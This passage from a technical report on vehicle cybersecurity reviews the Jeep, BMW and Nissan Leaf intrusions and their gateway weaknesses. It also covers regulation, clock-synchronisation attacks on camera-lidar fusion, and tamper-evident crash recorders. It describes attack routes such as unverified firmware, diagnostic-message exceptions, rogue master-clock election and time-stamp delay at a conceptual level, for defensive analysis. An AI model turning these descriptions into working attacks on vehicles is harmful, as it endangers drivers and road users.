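| Functions reached | Steering, brakes, engine | Restarts of several ECUs, and movement of the driver's seat below 6 km/h | Steering, doors, mirrors, lights, wipers, horn |

The Jeep's radio was connected to both of the car's CAN networks, one of which included the steering and brakes, with no separate gateway between them. However, a second chip inside the radio handled all CAN messages, so an intruder in the main processor could not send arbitrary ones. *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (Miller, 2019) reports that this barrier failed because the chip accepted new software without verifying it. Other researchers defeated a gateway in a Tesla Model S in the same way. Miller doubts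 that the Jeep research would have gone beyond the radio if the chip had verified its software.

The second chip in the Leaf verified its software during updates and at every start, and its normal interface accepted only listed CAN messages. Evdokimov and Motspan found a programming error in how the chip processed requests from the main processor, rather than breaking the signature check. *CVE-2025-32058* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the error as critical. Signed software is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the program that reads messages from the exposed side must also handle malformed ones safely.

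Exceptions for diagnostic messages weakened the gateways in both the BMW and the Leaf. BMW's gateway had a list of permitted commands, but standard diagnostic jobs could still restart ECUs on other networks. Most ECUs responded to diagnostic messages even at normal driving speed.

The Leaf's gateway blocked 87% of the 2,048 possible identifiers from passing from the infotainment network to the chassis network. Of the 260 it let through, 256 formed one continuous range that included the diagnostic messages, which mattered most. A better filter would also check the data in each message, so that it could allow requests for fault codes but reject commands while the car is moving. Better still, the carmaker could prevent the infotainment computer from sending diagnostic commands to the steering.

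An ECU can also reject a command that has passed the gateway. In the BMW, the seat moved only below 6 kilometres per hour. In the Jeep, Valasek and Miller could at first control the steering only at low speed because their method depended on diagnostic commands, but Miller reports that further research made it possible to control steering and braking at speed.

The Jeep's brake ECU also compared messages, and it switched off collision prevention when it received forged requests to brake alongside genuine messages not to brake. A Toyota Prius the pair had tested earlier followed whichever message arrived more often, so they could make it brake by sending many forged messages. The Jeep's response was better for a car with a driver, but in a driverless car an intruder could use it to disable a function the car needs. A driverless car would therefore require a second, independent way to brake.

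SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that the researchers could turn the Leaf's steering wheel while the car was moving. Evdokimov and Motspan list no commands for the accelerator or brakes. This does not show that the gateway protected those systems, because it let the diagnostic block into the chassis network too.

The repairs mostly blocked remote access to the radio. Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, released software in July 2015 that stopped the radio from accepting incoming internet connections. The mobile operator Sprint blocked the vulnerable connection on its network. ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, a US government advisory, says Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and mailed owners USB sticks with the software. The advisory lists Ram, Dodge and Chrysler models as well as Jeeps. These measures kept intruders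 out of the radio, but Valasek and Miller describe no change to the barrier behind it.

BMW's telematics units had accepted commands sent by text message, such as unlocking the doors, although the design called for a secure connection to BMW's server. BMW could fix this more quickly because it could change the units' configuration remotely. It switched the affected services off by default. When an owner requests one, the server now enables it briefly over an encrypted connection. BMW completed this rollout in summer 2018 and offered further software updates through dealers.

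Nissan confirmed the Leaf findings in January 2024 but declined to tell SecurityWeek what countermeasures it had taken, so outsiders cannot judge whether the gateway is now stricter. In September 2024, thirteen months after the researchers first reported the flaws, Bosch, which made the infotainment unit, told them it had received no information about the flaws from Nissan.

These repairs might not reveal the next intrusion. Miller writes that the pair attacked their Jeep hundreds of times and that it never reported a problem to the manufacturer.

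### What models of vehicle networks add

Researchers can break into only a few cars, but a mathematical model can compare many designs. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2021), in *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on CPS Security*, modelled a carmaker that divides a fixed security budget among the units an attacker might pass through. The attacker then chooses the most damaging path. If the carmaker spends x on a unit with an initial probability of compromise p₀, the probability falls to:

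p = p₀ × e⁻ˣ

With a budget of 10 units, the best strategy was to spend everything on the infotainment computer and the entry points leading to it, and nothing on the gateway. The table shows the calculation for the path that starts with Wi-Fi. The last column is the loss at each component multiplied by the probability that the attacker reaches it.

| Unit | Loss if compromised | Initial probability | Spending | Expected loss |
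|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi | 1 | 0.207 | 2.36 | 0.0195 |
| Infotainment | 10 | 0.119 | 1.52 | 0.0051 |
| Gateway | 50 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.0030 |
| Vehicle network | 100 | 0.207 | 0 | 0.0013 |

The total expected loss is 0.0289, and the vehicle network contributes only 4% of it. Even a perfect safeguard just before that network could therefore reduce it by at most 4%. This helps explain why Oruganti and colleagues found that extra safeguards near the entry points helped far more than one just before the target.

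The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed losses. In the model, control of the vehicle network is only 100 times as bad as a Wi-Fi break-in. At 10,000 times as bad, the vehicle network would account for 82% of the expected loss with the same spending, and a safeguard protecting it would be very valuable. Carmakers concerned about crashes should not use this result to justify a weak gateway.

Other assumptions in the model are questionable. It treats both sides as having perfect information and takes its probabilities from CVSS, a scoring system for software vulnerabilities that does not measure how often attacks succeed. It bases losses on ASIL ratings, which were designed for accidental faults.

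In the model, comparing independent sources of information also reduced the expected loss slightly, by about 3% with one extra sensor that the attacker had to deceive and by about 5% with three.

Formal verification does not require estimating probabilities. *Process-Mining of Hypertraces* (Figge, Knuplesch and colleagues, 2026), a study from Leipzig University and Mercedes-Benz Tech Innovation, uses a program that searches for every way to violate a security property. In the study's model, battery data travels from an ECU in a protected inner network through a gateway to the telematics unit, and then to the manufacturer. Checking two properties against every combination of attacker read and write access to four computers and three networks gives 32,768 cases.

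An attacker could read the battery data with read access at just one point, such as the telematics unit. To forge a message, the attacker needed both the battery ECU's secret key and write access to the telematics unit, the gateway or one of the vehicle's two networks.

Figge and colleagues made the protocol fictional and deliberately insecure, so the results do not describe a Mercedes. They also left out attacks that block or delay messages, which could be as dangerous for braking as forged ones. The method is still useful because it identifies exactly which combinations of break-ins a design can withstand. But it assumes that the software follows the model, so it would miss defects like the programming error in the Leaf's second chip.

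### UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicles in countries that apply it, including the members of the EU. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers cars, lorries and other vehicles with at least one ECU. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance* explains that a carmaker needs two approvals. The first is a certificate, valid for up to three years, for how the company manages cybersecurity. The second is for each vehicle type and requires a risk assessment, proportionate countermeasures, testing, and the ability to detect and respond to attacks.

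Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats and countermeasures. Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* counts 69 ways in the annex to attack a vehicle, including through communication channels and update procedures. One listed threat is bypassing network separation through an unprotected gateway. The countermeasures include checking that incoming messages are authentic and intact, and using secure update procedures.

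The regulation does not prescribe a particular gateway or network layout, so a carmaker can choose the design but has to justify it to the approval authority. According to the text on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, a carmaker may use another appropriate countermeasure for vehicle types first approved before July 2024 if one from Annex 5 is not technically feasible.

ISO/SAE 21434 describes the engineering process behind such a justification. Engineers identify what an attacker could damage, trace possible attack paths, rate the impact and feasibility of each attack, and derive security requirements. For a gateway, they would have to consider what happens if an intruder already controls the infotainment computer. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says the regulation's requirements map closely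 to this standard. It similarly links UN Regulation 156, on software updates, to ISO 24089.

These rules address the weaknesses in the three cars, but they rely on the carmaker's analysis. A team that considers diagnostic messages from the infotainment computer legitimate could still approve a filter like the Leaf's. An assessor would then have to notice that the permitted messages include steering commands.

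### Weak targets or general flaws

Carmakers can reasonably object that researchers choose vulnerable cars. Valasek and Miller compared the designs of many vehicles and selected the Jeep because it had many entry points, a simple network, and computer-controlled steering and braking. Two other vehicles looked like similarly promising targets. Published research also favours successful attacks, since a team that cannot get past a gateway has less to present at a conference. Miller's remark about abandoning the Jeep research suggests that some boundaries that withstood attack never appear in the literature.

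The same flaws recur across these cars, which suggests that the cars are not unusual. The diagnostic exception appeared in BMW and Nissan cars from different suppliers. BMW's problem affected two generations of gateway, and unverified software defeated the barriers in both the Jeep and the Tesla. Many other models probably have the diagnostic exception too, because every carmaker needs to diagnose ECUs on all its networks. Shared suppliers can also spread a flaw across brands.

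The prevalence of these flaws is unknown. Miller noted in 2019 that there was no public data on how many manufacturers placed a gateway between infotainment and steering, or how many of their ECUs verified new software. All three cars were built before the EU required Regulation 155 approval for every new car in July 2024, so their flaws are not evidence of how well newer designs resist attack. A fairer test would choose recent models at random, give researchers the same time and access to each, and publish the results for every boundary tested, including those that held.

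## Clocks shared by the onboard systems

Time slots on an Ethernet network work only if the devices' clocks are synchronized. Several other safety functions depend on a common time, so nearly every onboard computer shares a clock in some form. A wrong time can disturb steering and braking even if every gateway and memory partition works as designed.

### What needs a common time

Driving software has to match each camera image with a lidar scan from the same moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) gives typical rates of 30–60 images and 10–20 scans per second, so the two rarely coincide exactly. The software compares time-stamps, pairs the closest readings and rejects pairs that are too far apart. On the paper's test network, the limit was 100 milliseconds. A car at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres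 per hour) travels 3 metres in that time.

Receivers also use time-stamps to detect stale messages. A brake ECU that rejects requests more than 50 milliseconds old has to compare the sender's time-stamp with its own clock. Event recorders need a common time so that investigators can put entries from different ECUs in order.

Vehicles that coordinate with each other need clocks that agree. Le Lann gives the example of a vehicle that travels at 90 kilometres per hour and reports its position once a second. If one neighbour misses a report, its record of the vehicle's position is 25 metres behind that of a neighbour that received it. A time-stamp at least shows how old the recorded position is.

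Some prototypes run without a common time. The computers in the self-driving Maserati that Ferraro and colleagues tested were not synchronised, so the team could reserve bandwidth but could not use time slots.

### Le Lann's shared clock

In Le Lann's design, the robotics and coordination parts share a clock aligned to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Satellite signals keep the clock aligned, and back-up clocks keep time when the signals are lost, for example in a tunnel. The shared clock lets the robotics part combine a neighbour's braking message with its own radar data without converting between two clocks.

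Vehicles also use the clock to detect impostors. Each vehicle in a group may transmit only at UTC times that depend on its position in the group, so its neighbours can recognise a message sent at any other time as false. The vehicle's own tamper-proof device applies the same rule and records the UTC time of any violation.

If the shared clock is 20 milliseconds fast, the vehicle transmits 20 milliseconds early. A tamper-proof device that uses the same clock does not detect the error, and neighbouring vehicles may mistake an honest vehicle for an attacker. Le Lann does not specify an integrity level for the clock or a limit on how far the back-up clocks may drift.

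### From the satellite to the time-stamp

In a typical design, the time reaches a sensor reading in five steps:

1. A satellite receiver calculates UTC from the signals of several satellites.
2. A local oscillator, usually a quartz crystal, keeps time between satellite readings and during outages.
3. A master clock sends the time to the other ECUs over Ethernet. The usual protocol is IEEE 802.1AS, the synchronisation standard for time-sensitive networks.
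4. Each ECU adjusts its own clock to match the master.
5. The sensor, or the ECU that reads it, attaches the time to each measurement.

The master's message takes time to arrive, so each device measures the delay to its neighbour. It sends a request at time t₁, which the neighbour receives at t₂. The neighbour replies at t₃, and the reply arrives at t₄. The one-way delay is:

delay = ((t₄ − t₁) − (t₃ − t₂)) / 2

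The device adds this delay to the time in the master's message. *Vulnerability Analysis of Time Synchronization in Automotive Ethernet* (Kakade, Chou and Torcato, 2022) reports a simulation in which the ECUs agreed to within about 100 nanoseconds. A car at 30 metres per second moves 3 micrometres in that time. The fifth step can cause much larger errors. If an ECU stamps an image on arrival instead of at exposure, the time-stamp may be tens of milliseconds late.

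IEEE 802.1AS includes an election to choose the master. Every device that can serve as master announces its priority and the quality of its clock, and all devices apply the same rules to select the best candidate. If the master's announcements stop, the remaining candidates repeat the election.

A carmaker can also choose the master clock in advance. Kakade and colleagues simulated two such masters that sent the time in both directions around a ring of switches. When the first master failed, the ECUs could use the second. When one switch stopped forwarding time messages, the ECU behind it had only its own oscillator to keep time, even with two masters.

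### How far clocks drift

An oscillator that is off by 1 part per million gains or loses one microsecond every second. Over an hour this amounts to:

3,600 s × 0.000001 = 0.0036 s = 3.6 ms

Cheap quartz oscillators can be off by tens of parts per million, and temperature changes their rate.

| Oscillator error | Drift in one minute | Drift in one hour | Time to drift 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 part per million | 0.06 ms | 3.6 ms | 2.8 hours |
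| 10 parts per million | 0.6 ms | 36 ms | 17 minutes |
| 50 parts per million | 3 ms | 180 ms | 3.3 minutes |

The resulting position error is the relative speed multiplied by the time difference. If the camera and lidar clocks differ by 10 milliseconds in a car at 30 metres per second, a stationary object appears displaced by:

30 m/s × 0.010 s = 0.3 m

For an oncoming car at the same speed, the displacement is 0.6 metres. The mismatch is clearest for nearby objects to the side, where 0.3 metres can shift a pedestrian's lidar points onto the background of the image.

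### Errors in every clock and errors in one

If all the clocks in a car are 50 milliseconds fast, a camera image and a lidar scan taken at the same moment have the same time-stamp error, so the software still pairs them correctly.

An error in the shared clock still disrupts coordination with other vehicles. Suppose the clock is 50 milliseconds ahead and a neighbour travelling at 30 metres per second reports where it was 100 milliseconds ago. The car calculates that 150 milliseconds have passed and places the neighbour 1.5 metres too far ahead. The car also transmits outside its permitted times and may reject fresh messages as stale.

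If only the lidar's clock is 50 milliseconds fast, the software pairs each scan with an image taken 50 milliseconds later, by which time the car has moved 1.5 metres. The time-stamps match, so a check that compares only time-stamps finds no error. Messages to other vehicles still go out on time, but they may contain wrong positions for the objects the car has detected.

An error in the common time leaves sensor fusion unaffected only if all the sensors use that time and the error stays constant. A satellite position stamped with the receiver's own, correct time would not match the other readings. A change in the error would distort calculated speeds. If a radar measures a gap that shrinks from 60 to 57 metres in 100 milliseconds, the closing speed is 30 metres per second. If all the clocks jump forward by 50 milliseconds between the two measurements, the software calculates only 20 metres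 per second and may brake too late.

### The clock as a common cause of failure

A main computer and its fallback may have separate power supplies and different chips, but a dependent failure analysis still has to include the clock they share.

| Failure | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The master or a switch fails | The ECUs' clocks slowly drift apart |
| Jump | The master restarts with the wrong time | Speeds and message ages are wrong |
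| Drift | An oscillator overheats | One clock gradually departs from the others, or all depart from UTC |
| False satellite signals | A nearby transmitter imitates satellites | All onboard clocks follow a wrong UTC |
| Altered time-stamps | An intruder controls a sensor's ECU | The software pairs readings from different moments |

Losing the master clock is the easiest of these failures to tolerate. If two clocks each drift by 50 parts per million in opposite directions, they differ by 1 millisecond after a ten-second safe stop. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 3 centimetres in that time. The clocks take 100 seconds to differ by 10 milliseconds. A car that loses its master clock therefore has time to stop, provided that its computers keep running on their own oscillators instead of shutting down.

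A master clock that keeps running with the wrong time is more dangerous than one that stops, because the other devices follow it. *Performance Analysis for Deterministic System using Time Sensitive Network* (2024) notes that the protocol cannot tolerate errors in the master. In *TIMESAFE* (2024), an attack on a mobile network's master election introduced errors throughout the network and caused a complete outage of a base station.

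Attackers can also exploit the delay measurement, which assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If an intruder delays every message from the master's side by 2 milliseconds, without changing its contents, the calculation attributes 1 millisecond to each direction and the receiving clock runs 1 millisecond behind.

A sudden jump of one second caused by false satellite signals is easy to detect, but a gradual shift is harder because a shift of 1 microsecond per second looks the same as an oscillator error of 1 part per million. If the car has to tolerate an error of 50 parts per million, an attacker could shift its time by 10 milliseconds undetected in just over three minutes. A better oscillator permits a stricter check, and at 1 part per million the same shift would take almost three hours. Since all the onboard clocks follow the false time together, the main damage is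 to coordination with other vehicles.

### Experiments with wrong time-stamps

Luo and Suh showed in *WIP* (2022), a work-in-progress paper, that a correct clock does not guarantee correct time-stamps. They considered a program that reads a sensor and then a trusted clock. The program runs in a protected area of the processor, so a compromised operating system cannot alter the data. But the operating system can interrupt the program between the two readings, which makes the time-stamp too late.

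They imitated these interruptions in a simulated robot that drove down a straight corridor at no more than 0.5 metres per second. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, its largest deviation from a straight line rose from 0.171 to 0.647 metres. At that speed, the delay directly causes a position error of at most 0.05 metres. The rest of the increase probably came from the steering, which reacted to incorrect wall positions and made the robot swing from side to side. A slow robot is weak evidence about cars, but the result shows that the displacement formula can underestimate the final error.

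In newer experiments with recordings from real cars, Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues delayed either the camera or the lidar data for four object detectors (*Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, 2025). The table gives the share of vehicles each detector found in urban traffic.

| Detector and how it combines the sensors | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | Lidar 200 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|
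| VirConv-L: raw data | 83% | 81% | 76% |
| EPNet: features extracted from each sensor | 89% | 80% | 23% |
| CLOCs: finished detections from each sensor | 84% | 22% | 20% |
| Frustum ConvNet: camera detections select the lidar points | 67% | 21% | 21% |

The detector that combines raw data coped best, but there was only one detector of each kind, so its success may not be due to combining raw data. The recordings did not allow delays shorter than 200 milliseconds, so the results apply to attacks and serious faults and provide little evidence about a mismatch of 10 milliseconds.

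Shahriar and colleagues tested shorter delays. When lidar data arrived one frame (about 100 milliseconds) late, the MVXNet detector's score for detecting cars fell from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100. Delaying the camera data had almost no effect. For another detector, BEVFusion, a one-frame delay lowered the score from 88.8 to 30.5 when it affected only the lidar, and to 9.6 when it affected both sensors.

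The last figure is consistent with the claim that a common clock error leaves fusion intact, because the experiment delayed the data itself. The detector received old images and scans, so it reported where the cars had been. A common clock error changes only the time-stamps on fresh data. In a separate test of tracking, which follows the same cars from frame to frame, an equal delay of five frames on both sensors reduced accuracy by only 1.4%, while random delays that differed between the sensors reduced it by 60.5%.

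They also attacked the clocks directly, on a network of four Raspberry Pi computers. Three handled camera data, lidar data and fusion. The fourth announced a better clock than the others, was elected as the reference clock and repeatedly set the time back by 0.2 seconds. The fusion computer then accepted pairs of readings from different moments as matching.

This result matters for partitioning because the fourth computer sent no sensor data or driving commands. A compromised infotainment computer that can take part in the election could do the same, and a gateway that filters only steering and brake commands would not stop it.

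Shahriar and colleagues used a driving simulator to test attacks in which an intruder resends old lidar scans with new timestamps. In one test, the simulated car collided head-on with a truck, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The researchers did not test a physical car, and the attacks require access to the onboard network. The Jeep and Leaf studies suggest that a determined attacker can get that access.

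Data can also arrive late in a car with well-synchronised clocks and no intruder. In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) found that processing and transmission sometimes made camera or lidar data one frame late during a 30-minute drive in a busy area by a car from the robotaxi company Zoox. When they delayed all camera images by 100 milliseconds, the detector's score for pedestrians fell from 28.2% to 6.3%.

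Adding a small amount of artificially delayed data to the training set raised the score under the same delay to 26.8%. Both versions of the detector received the time difference between each lidar point and the image, so the detector needed both accurate time-stamps and training in how to use them.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to send time signals in one direction only, from the safety-critical side to the infotainment side. The carmaker can fix in advance which devices may act as master and have the network switches discard time announcements from all others. This would have stopped the rogue master in the experiment. The car then needs a predefined way to switch to a second master, because the devices no longer elect one among themselves.

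Authentication prevents an intruder from forging time messages but not from delaying them. The protocol in *PTPsec* (Finkenzeller, Butowski and colleagues, 2024) looks for such delays by comparing travel times in the two directions, and the paper reports that it detected and mitigated every attack tested. The sensor's hardware should record the time at the moment of measurement to prevent the interruptions that Luo and Suh described.

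An independent watchdog clock can detect jumps in the master's time. Suppose the master sends the time every 125 milliseconds, and its oscillator and the watchdog's are each accurate to 50 parts per million. The two should then differ by no more than 12.5 microseconds over that interval, so a jump of 1 millisecond is easy to detect. The watchdog needs its own oscillator, because if it shares one with the processor it monitors, both slow down together and comparing them cannot expose the error. Even an independent watchdog cannot detect an error that was present from the start.

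**Plausibility checks** can reveal some of the remaining errors. When a car brakes, the lidar, camera and wheel sensors should all register the change at the same time, so a sensor with a wrong clock appears to react too early or too late. The car can check satellite time against its own oscillator and another trusted source. *Authenticated time for detecting GNSS attacks* (2022) examines this approach.

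Researchers have also trained software to recognise camera and lidar data that were not recorded at the same time. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) describes one such detector, AION, designed as an add-on to existing perception software. A detector that checked ten camera-lidar pairs a second and wrongly rejected 1% of them would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average, so the car should require several alarms in a row before it starts a safe stop.

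If one of three master clocks is faulty, the other two can outvote it, but if all three get their time from one satellite antenna, false signals make all three wrong. The revised IEEE 802.1AS standard supports several masters at once, although *Performance Analysis for Deterministic System using Time Sensitive Network* notes that they are difficult to coordinate without an external reference.

### What integrity level a time source needs

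A clock inherits its ASIL from the functions that rely on it. If a 10-millisecond difference between the camera and lidar clocks could cause the car to miss a pedestrian, and the safety goal is rated ASIL D, the requirement to prevent or detect that difference is also ASIL D. A clock used only to display the time on the infotainment screen can be QM.

Meeting ASIL D across the whole chain from satellite receiver to sensor would be difficult, and the carmaker has no control over the satellites. The D(D) + QM(D) split is more practical. The receiver and master clock can be QM if an independent ASIL D monitor detects every dangerous time error by itself, within the fault-tolerant time interval. The monitor has to compare the clocks at the sensors, because checking only the master clock would miss an ECU that no longer follows it.

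If the monitor shows that the onboard clocks agree but UTC is doubtful, the car can stop coordinating with other vehicles, leave larger gaps and continue with its own sensors. If the sensors' clocks disagree, the car should stop using the doubtful sensor and make a safe stop if the others are not sufficient. The fallback computer must be able to complete that stop on its own oscillator, without time from the master clock.

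## Tamper-proof event recorders

After a crash, investigators want to know what the vehicle detected, who or what was controlling it, and in what order things happened. Accurate time-stamps help them only if a device stored the data and nobody has changed it since. Three kinds of device can do this:

- A crash recorder, officially an event data recorder, stores a few seconds of data around an impact, such as speed, braking and airbag deployment.
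- An automated-driving recorder logs when the automated system was in control and when it asked a person to take over.
- Le Lann's tamper-proof device records significant events and also checks the vehicle's behaviour against rules. If the vehicle breaks a rule, the device can order a stop.

### What the two ordinary recorders store

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the UN commission that hosts international vehicle rules, covers crash recorders in cars and light vans. A recorder under this regulation works in four steps:

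1. While the car is driving, the recorder keeps the latest few seconds of data in temporary memory and continuously overwrites them.
2. A change in speed of more than 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds triggers a recording. So does an airbag, or a device that protects pedestrians, such as a bonnet that pops up.
3. The recorder copies the data to permanent memory and adds measurements from the first quarter of a second of the impact.
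4. If an airbag or a pedestrian-protection device has fired, the recorder locks the record so that later events cannot overwrite it.

For the 5 seconds before an impact, the recorder samples speed, accelerator, brake and steering twice a second, along with the status of functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping. A brief tap on the brake between samples can go unrecorded, and a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres in that interval. The regulation excludes location, date, time, the driver's identity, sound and images.

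UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which UNECE describes as controlling a vehicle's speed and steering for extended periods without further commands from the driver. The regulation requires a recorder that adds a time-stamped entry whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a later amendment addressed additional entries for lane changes.

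Suppose an automated driving system issues a takeover request at 14:31:05, the driver takes over at 14:31:12, and the car crashes at 14:31:14. The crash recorder covers only the last 5 seconds before the crash, so it misses the request. The automated-driving recorder shows that the driver took 7 seconds to respond and then had 2 seconds to prevent the crash. But it does not show how hard the driver braked, so investigators need both records.

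### Le Lann's device and its stop rule

Le Lann's design has a tamper-proof device on each side of the partition. The one on the safety-critical side contains the rules, the log of violations and about 5,000 pseudonyms, temporary identities that the vehicle uses to sign requests to join a group. This device needs no updates over the mobile network because workshops or other secured places can supply new pseudonyms. The device on the non-safety-critical side holds pseudonyms for long-range messages such as traffic reports and accepts updates over the network. An intruder who took control of it might sign false traffic reports but could not use it to order a stop.

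One rule in the safety-critical device sets a minimum time between two short-range transmissions. Suppose the minimum is 20 milliseconds, and malware in the coordination part transmits again after 5:

1. The device compares the interval with the minimum and detects the violation.
2. It stores the violation with the UTC time.
3. It orders a stop. The coordination part informs the robotics part, which takes control.
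4. The robotics part switches on red flashing lights and slows down until it can halt safely, for example in a parking spot or emergency lane.
5. The vehicle sends the authorities an encrypted message with its location, some of the recorded data and a certificate that lets them identify it.

Le Lann wants a physical stop because cancelling a vehicle's digital credentials only excludes it from the network. The vehicle would stay on the road and could still cause a crash. The timing rule, however, applies only to badly timed messages. If malware sends false information at permitted times, neighbouring vehicles have to detect the false information by comparing messages from several senders.

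### How a log reveals tampering

Someone with access to a recorder may want to change a recorded speed, delete an entry or replace the whole log. Designers can combine several protections against such tampering.

**Write-once storage** prevents changes to data after the first write. It suits short records of a crash, but a continuous log eventually fills it. At 1,000 bytes per second and ten hours of driving a day, a log grows by about 13 gigabytes a year, and camera images would need far more. The lock in UN Regulation 160 is a compromise that protects records of serious crashes and lets the recorder reuse the rest of its memory.

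A **hash chain** links each entry to all earlier ones. A hash is a short number calculated from data. The recorder calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so changing one entry changes every hash after it.

A toy version shows the effect. The recorder multiplies the previous fingerprint by 37, adds the speed and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts at 417, and the first speed is 48 kilometres per hour:

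417 × 37 + 48 = 15,477, which gives 477

Someone later changes the second speed from 71 to 51 to hide speeding.

| Entry | Recorded speed | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 km/h | 477 | 477 |
| 2 | 71 km/h, changed to 51 | 720 | 700 |
| 3 | 96 km/h | 736 | 996 |
| 4 | 112 km/h | 344 | 964 |

An investigator who recalculates the chain gets 700 for the second entry, but the log contains 720. If the forger also replaces 720 with 700, the third entry no longer matches. To hide the change, the forger has to replace every later fingerprint, including the last one.

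With only 1,000 possible fingerprints, a forger could easily find other data with the fingerprint 344. The widely used SHA-256 function has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same fingerprint.

**A digital signature** stops the forger from rebuilding the whole chain. A secure chip in the recorder signs the latest fingerprint with a private key that never leaves the chip, so the forger can calculate 964 but cannot sign it. The chip should also have a counter that only goes up. Otherwise someone could delete the last two entries and use an older, genuine signature to present the log up to 720 as complete.

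If the chip signs once every 10 seconds, a crash can leave up to 10 seconds of the most important data unsigned. The recorder therefore has to sign again after an impact, possibly without power from the car's battery.

**Back-up power** usually comes from a capacitor. Suppose saving and signing the data takes half a second at 2 watts, which requires 1 joule. For a capacitor that discharges from 12 to 6 volts:

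1 = ½ × C × (12² − 6²), so C ≈ 0.0185 farads

If saving the data takes twice as long, the capacitor must be twice as large. This became an issue in the United States when the road-safety agency NHTSA decided to extend crash recordings from 5 to 20 seconds and raise the sampling rate from two to ten per second, increasing the samples of each measurement from about 10 to 200. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), suppliers warned that larger capacitors could affect circuit boards, housings and mounting space, and might require new crash tests. A group of safety advocates replied that the change needed only minor software updates and a little more memory.

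The advocates are probably right about memory. Twenty measurements, each with 200 two-byte samples, take up only 8 kilobytes. The suppliers' point about power is harder to dismiss, because a recorder that loses power before saving the data is useless however much memory it has.

### False data and missing events

A valid signature shows that a particular chip signed the data and that nobody has changed them since. A signed log can still contain false data from a stuck sensor or a hacked ECU. Investigators can detect such errors only by comparing the log with independent evidence, such as skid marks, security camera footage or data from a second recorder with its own sensors.

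An event that never triggers a recording leaves no trace to protect. Suppose an 1,800-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 kilometres per hour. If the pedestrian is carried along by the car, its speed falls by:

50 × 75 / (1,800 + 75) = 2 km/h

Hitting a pedestrian typically changes a car's speed by well below the 8 kilometres per hour that triggers a crash recorder under UN Regulation 160. If no airbag fires and the car has no pop-up bonnet or similar device, a recorder that meets the regulation may store nothing about a fatal collision. A trigger based on hard braking would not help if the perception software failed to detect the pedestrian and the car never braked. Driverless cars therefore need to record continuously.

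A crash recorder can also miss an intrusion. It may store a sudden change in steering angle without recording that the command came from the infotainment network. Investigators could trace such an attack only if the car also logged the messages the gateway rejects and the source of each steering command.

### What the rules require

| Rule | What triggers a record | What it covers | What the data must survive | Access |
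|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 160, crash recorder | Sudden change in speed, airbag or pedestrian-protection device | 5 seconds before impact, at least three events | Loss of power, and impacts as severe as the UN's front and side crash tests | Left to national or regional law |
| US 49 CFR Part 563, crash recorder | Impact above a threshold, or an airbag | 5 seconds before impact, rising to 20 | Front and side crash tests | Carmaker must ensure that a reading tool is on sale |
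| UN Regulation 157, automated-driving recorder | System on or off, takeover request, emergency manoeuvre and similar events | One time-stamped entry per event | The same impacts as under Regulation 160 | Largely left to national or regional law |
| China's GB 44497-2024, automated-driving recorder | Type I: impacts, hard braking and certain other events. Type II: records continuously | Type I: individual events. Type II: all the time the system is active | Crash test, electrical disturbances and chemicals | Standard file format for export |

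UN Regulation 160 also forbids any way of switching the recorder off. The US rule applies only to vehicles that have a recorder, so a carmaker can legally leave the recorder out. However, safety advocates say over 99% of vehicles have one.

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006) standardised the recorders that carmakers were already fitting voluntarily. A later study found that 5 seconds of recording was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres in crashes at junctions or when a car left the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore required longer recordings, originally from September 2027. After carmakers objected, NHTSA delayed the start to September 2028, when the rule will apply to 25% of each large manufacturer's vehicles that have a recorder, rising to 100% in September 2031.

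According to the United Nations, Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. The carmakers' association OICA complained in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that the regulation lacked common rules on availability, access and retrieval, and that some countries wanted additional data, such as location. UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025) reports that the UN vehicle forum has since endorsed guidance on these recorders and that experts were discussing how to include them in new rules for automated driving.

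China's *GB 44497-2024* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2024) is the most demanding standard for automated driving, and has applied to new models seeking approval since 1 January 2026. Cars and light vans may have a Type I or Type II recorder, while buses and heavier lorries need Type II. A Type I recorder's triggers must include the automated system requesting braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, so that it can capture near misses. Type II suits driverless cars better because it does not depend on a trigger.

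### Which side the recorder belongs on

A recorder that only stores data can be QM, because its failure does not cause a crash. Its connection to the safety-critical side still has to be free from interference. The driving computer should send copies of its data without waiting for a reply, so that a frozen recorder cannot delay it. The network switch should discard anything the recorder sends towards the brakes, and a fuse should disconnect the recorder if it short-circuits.

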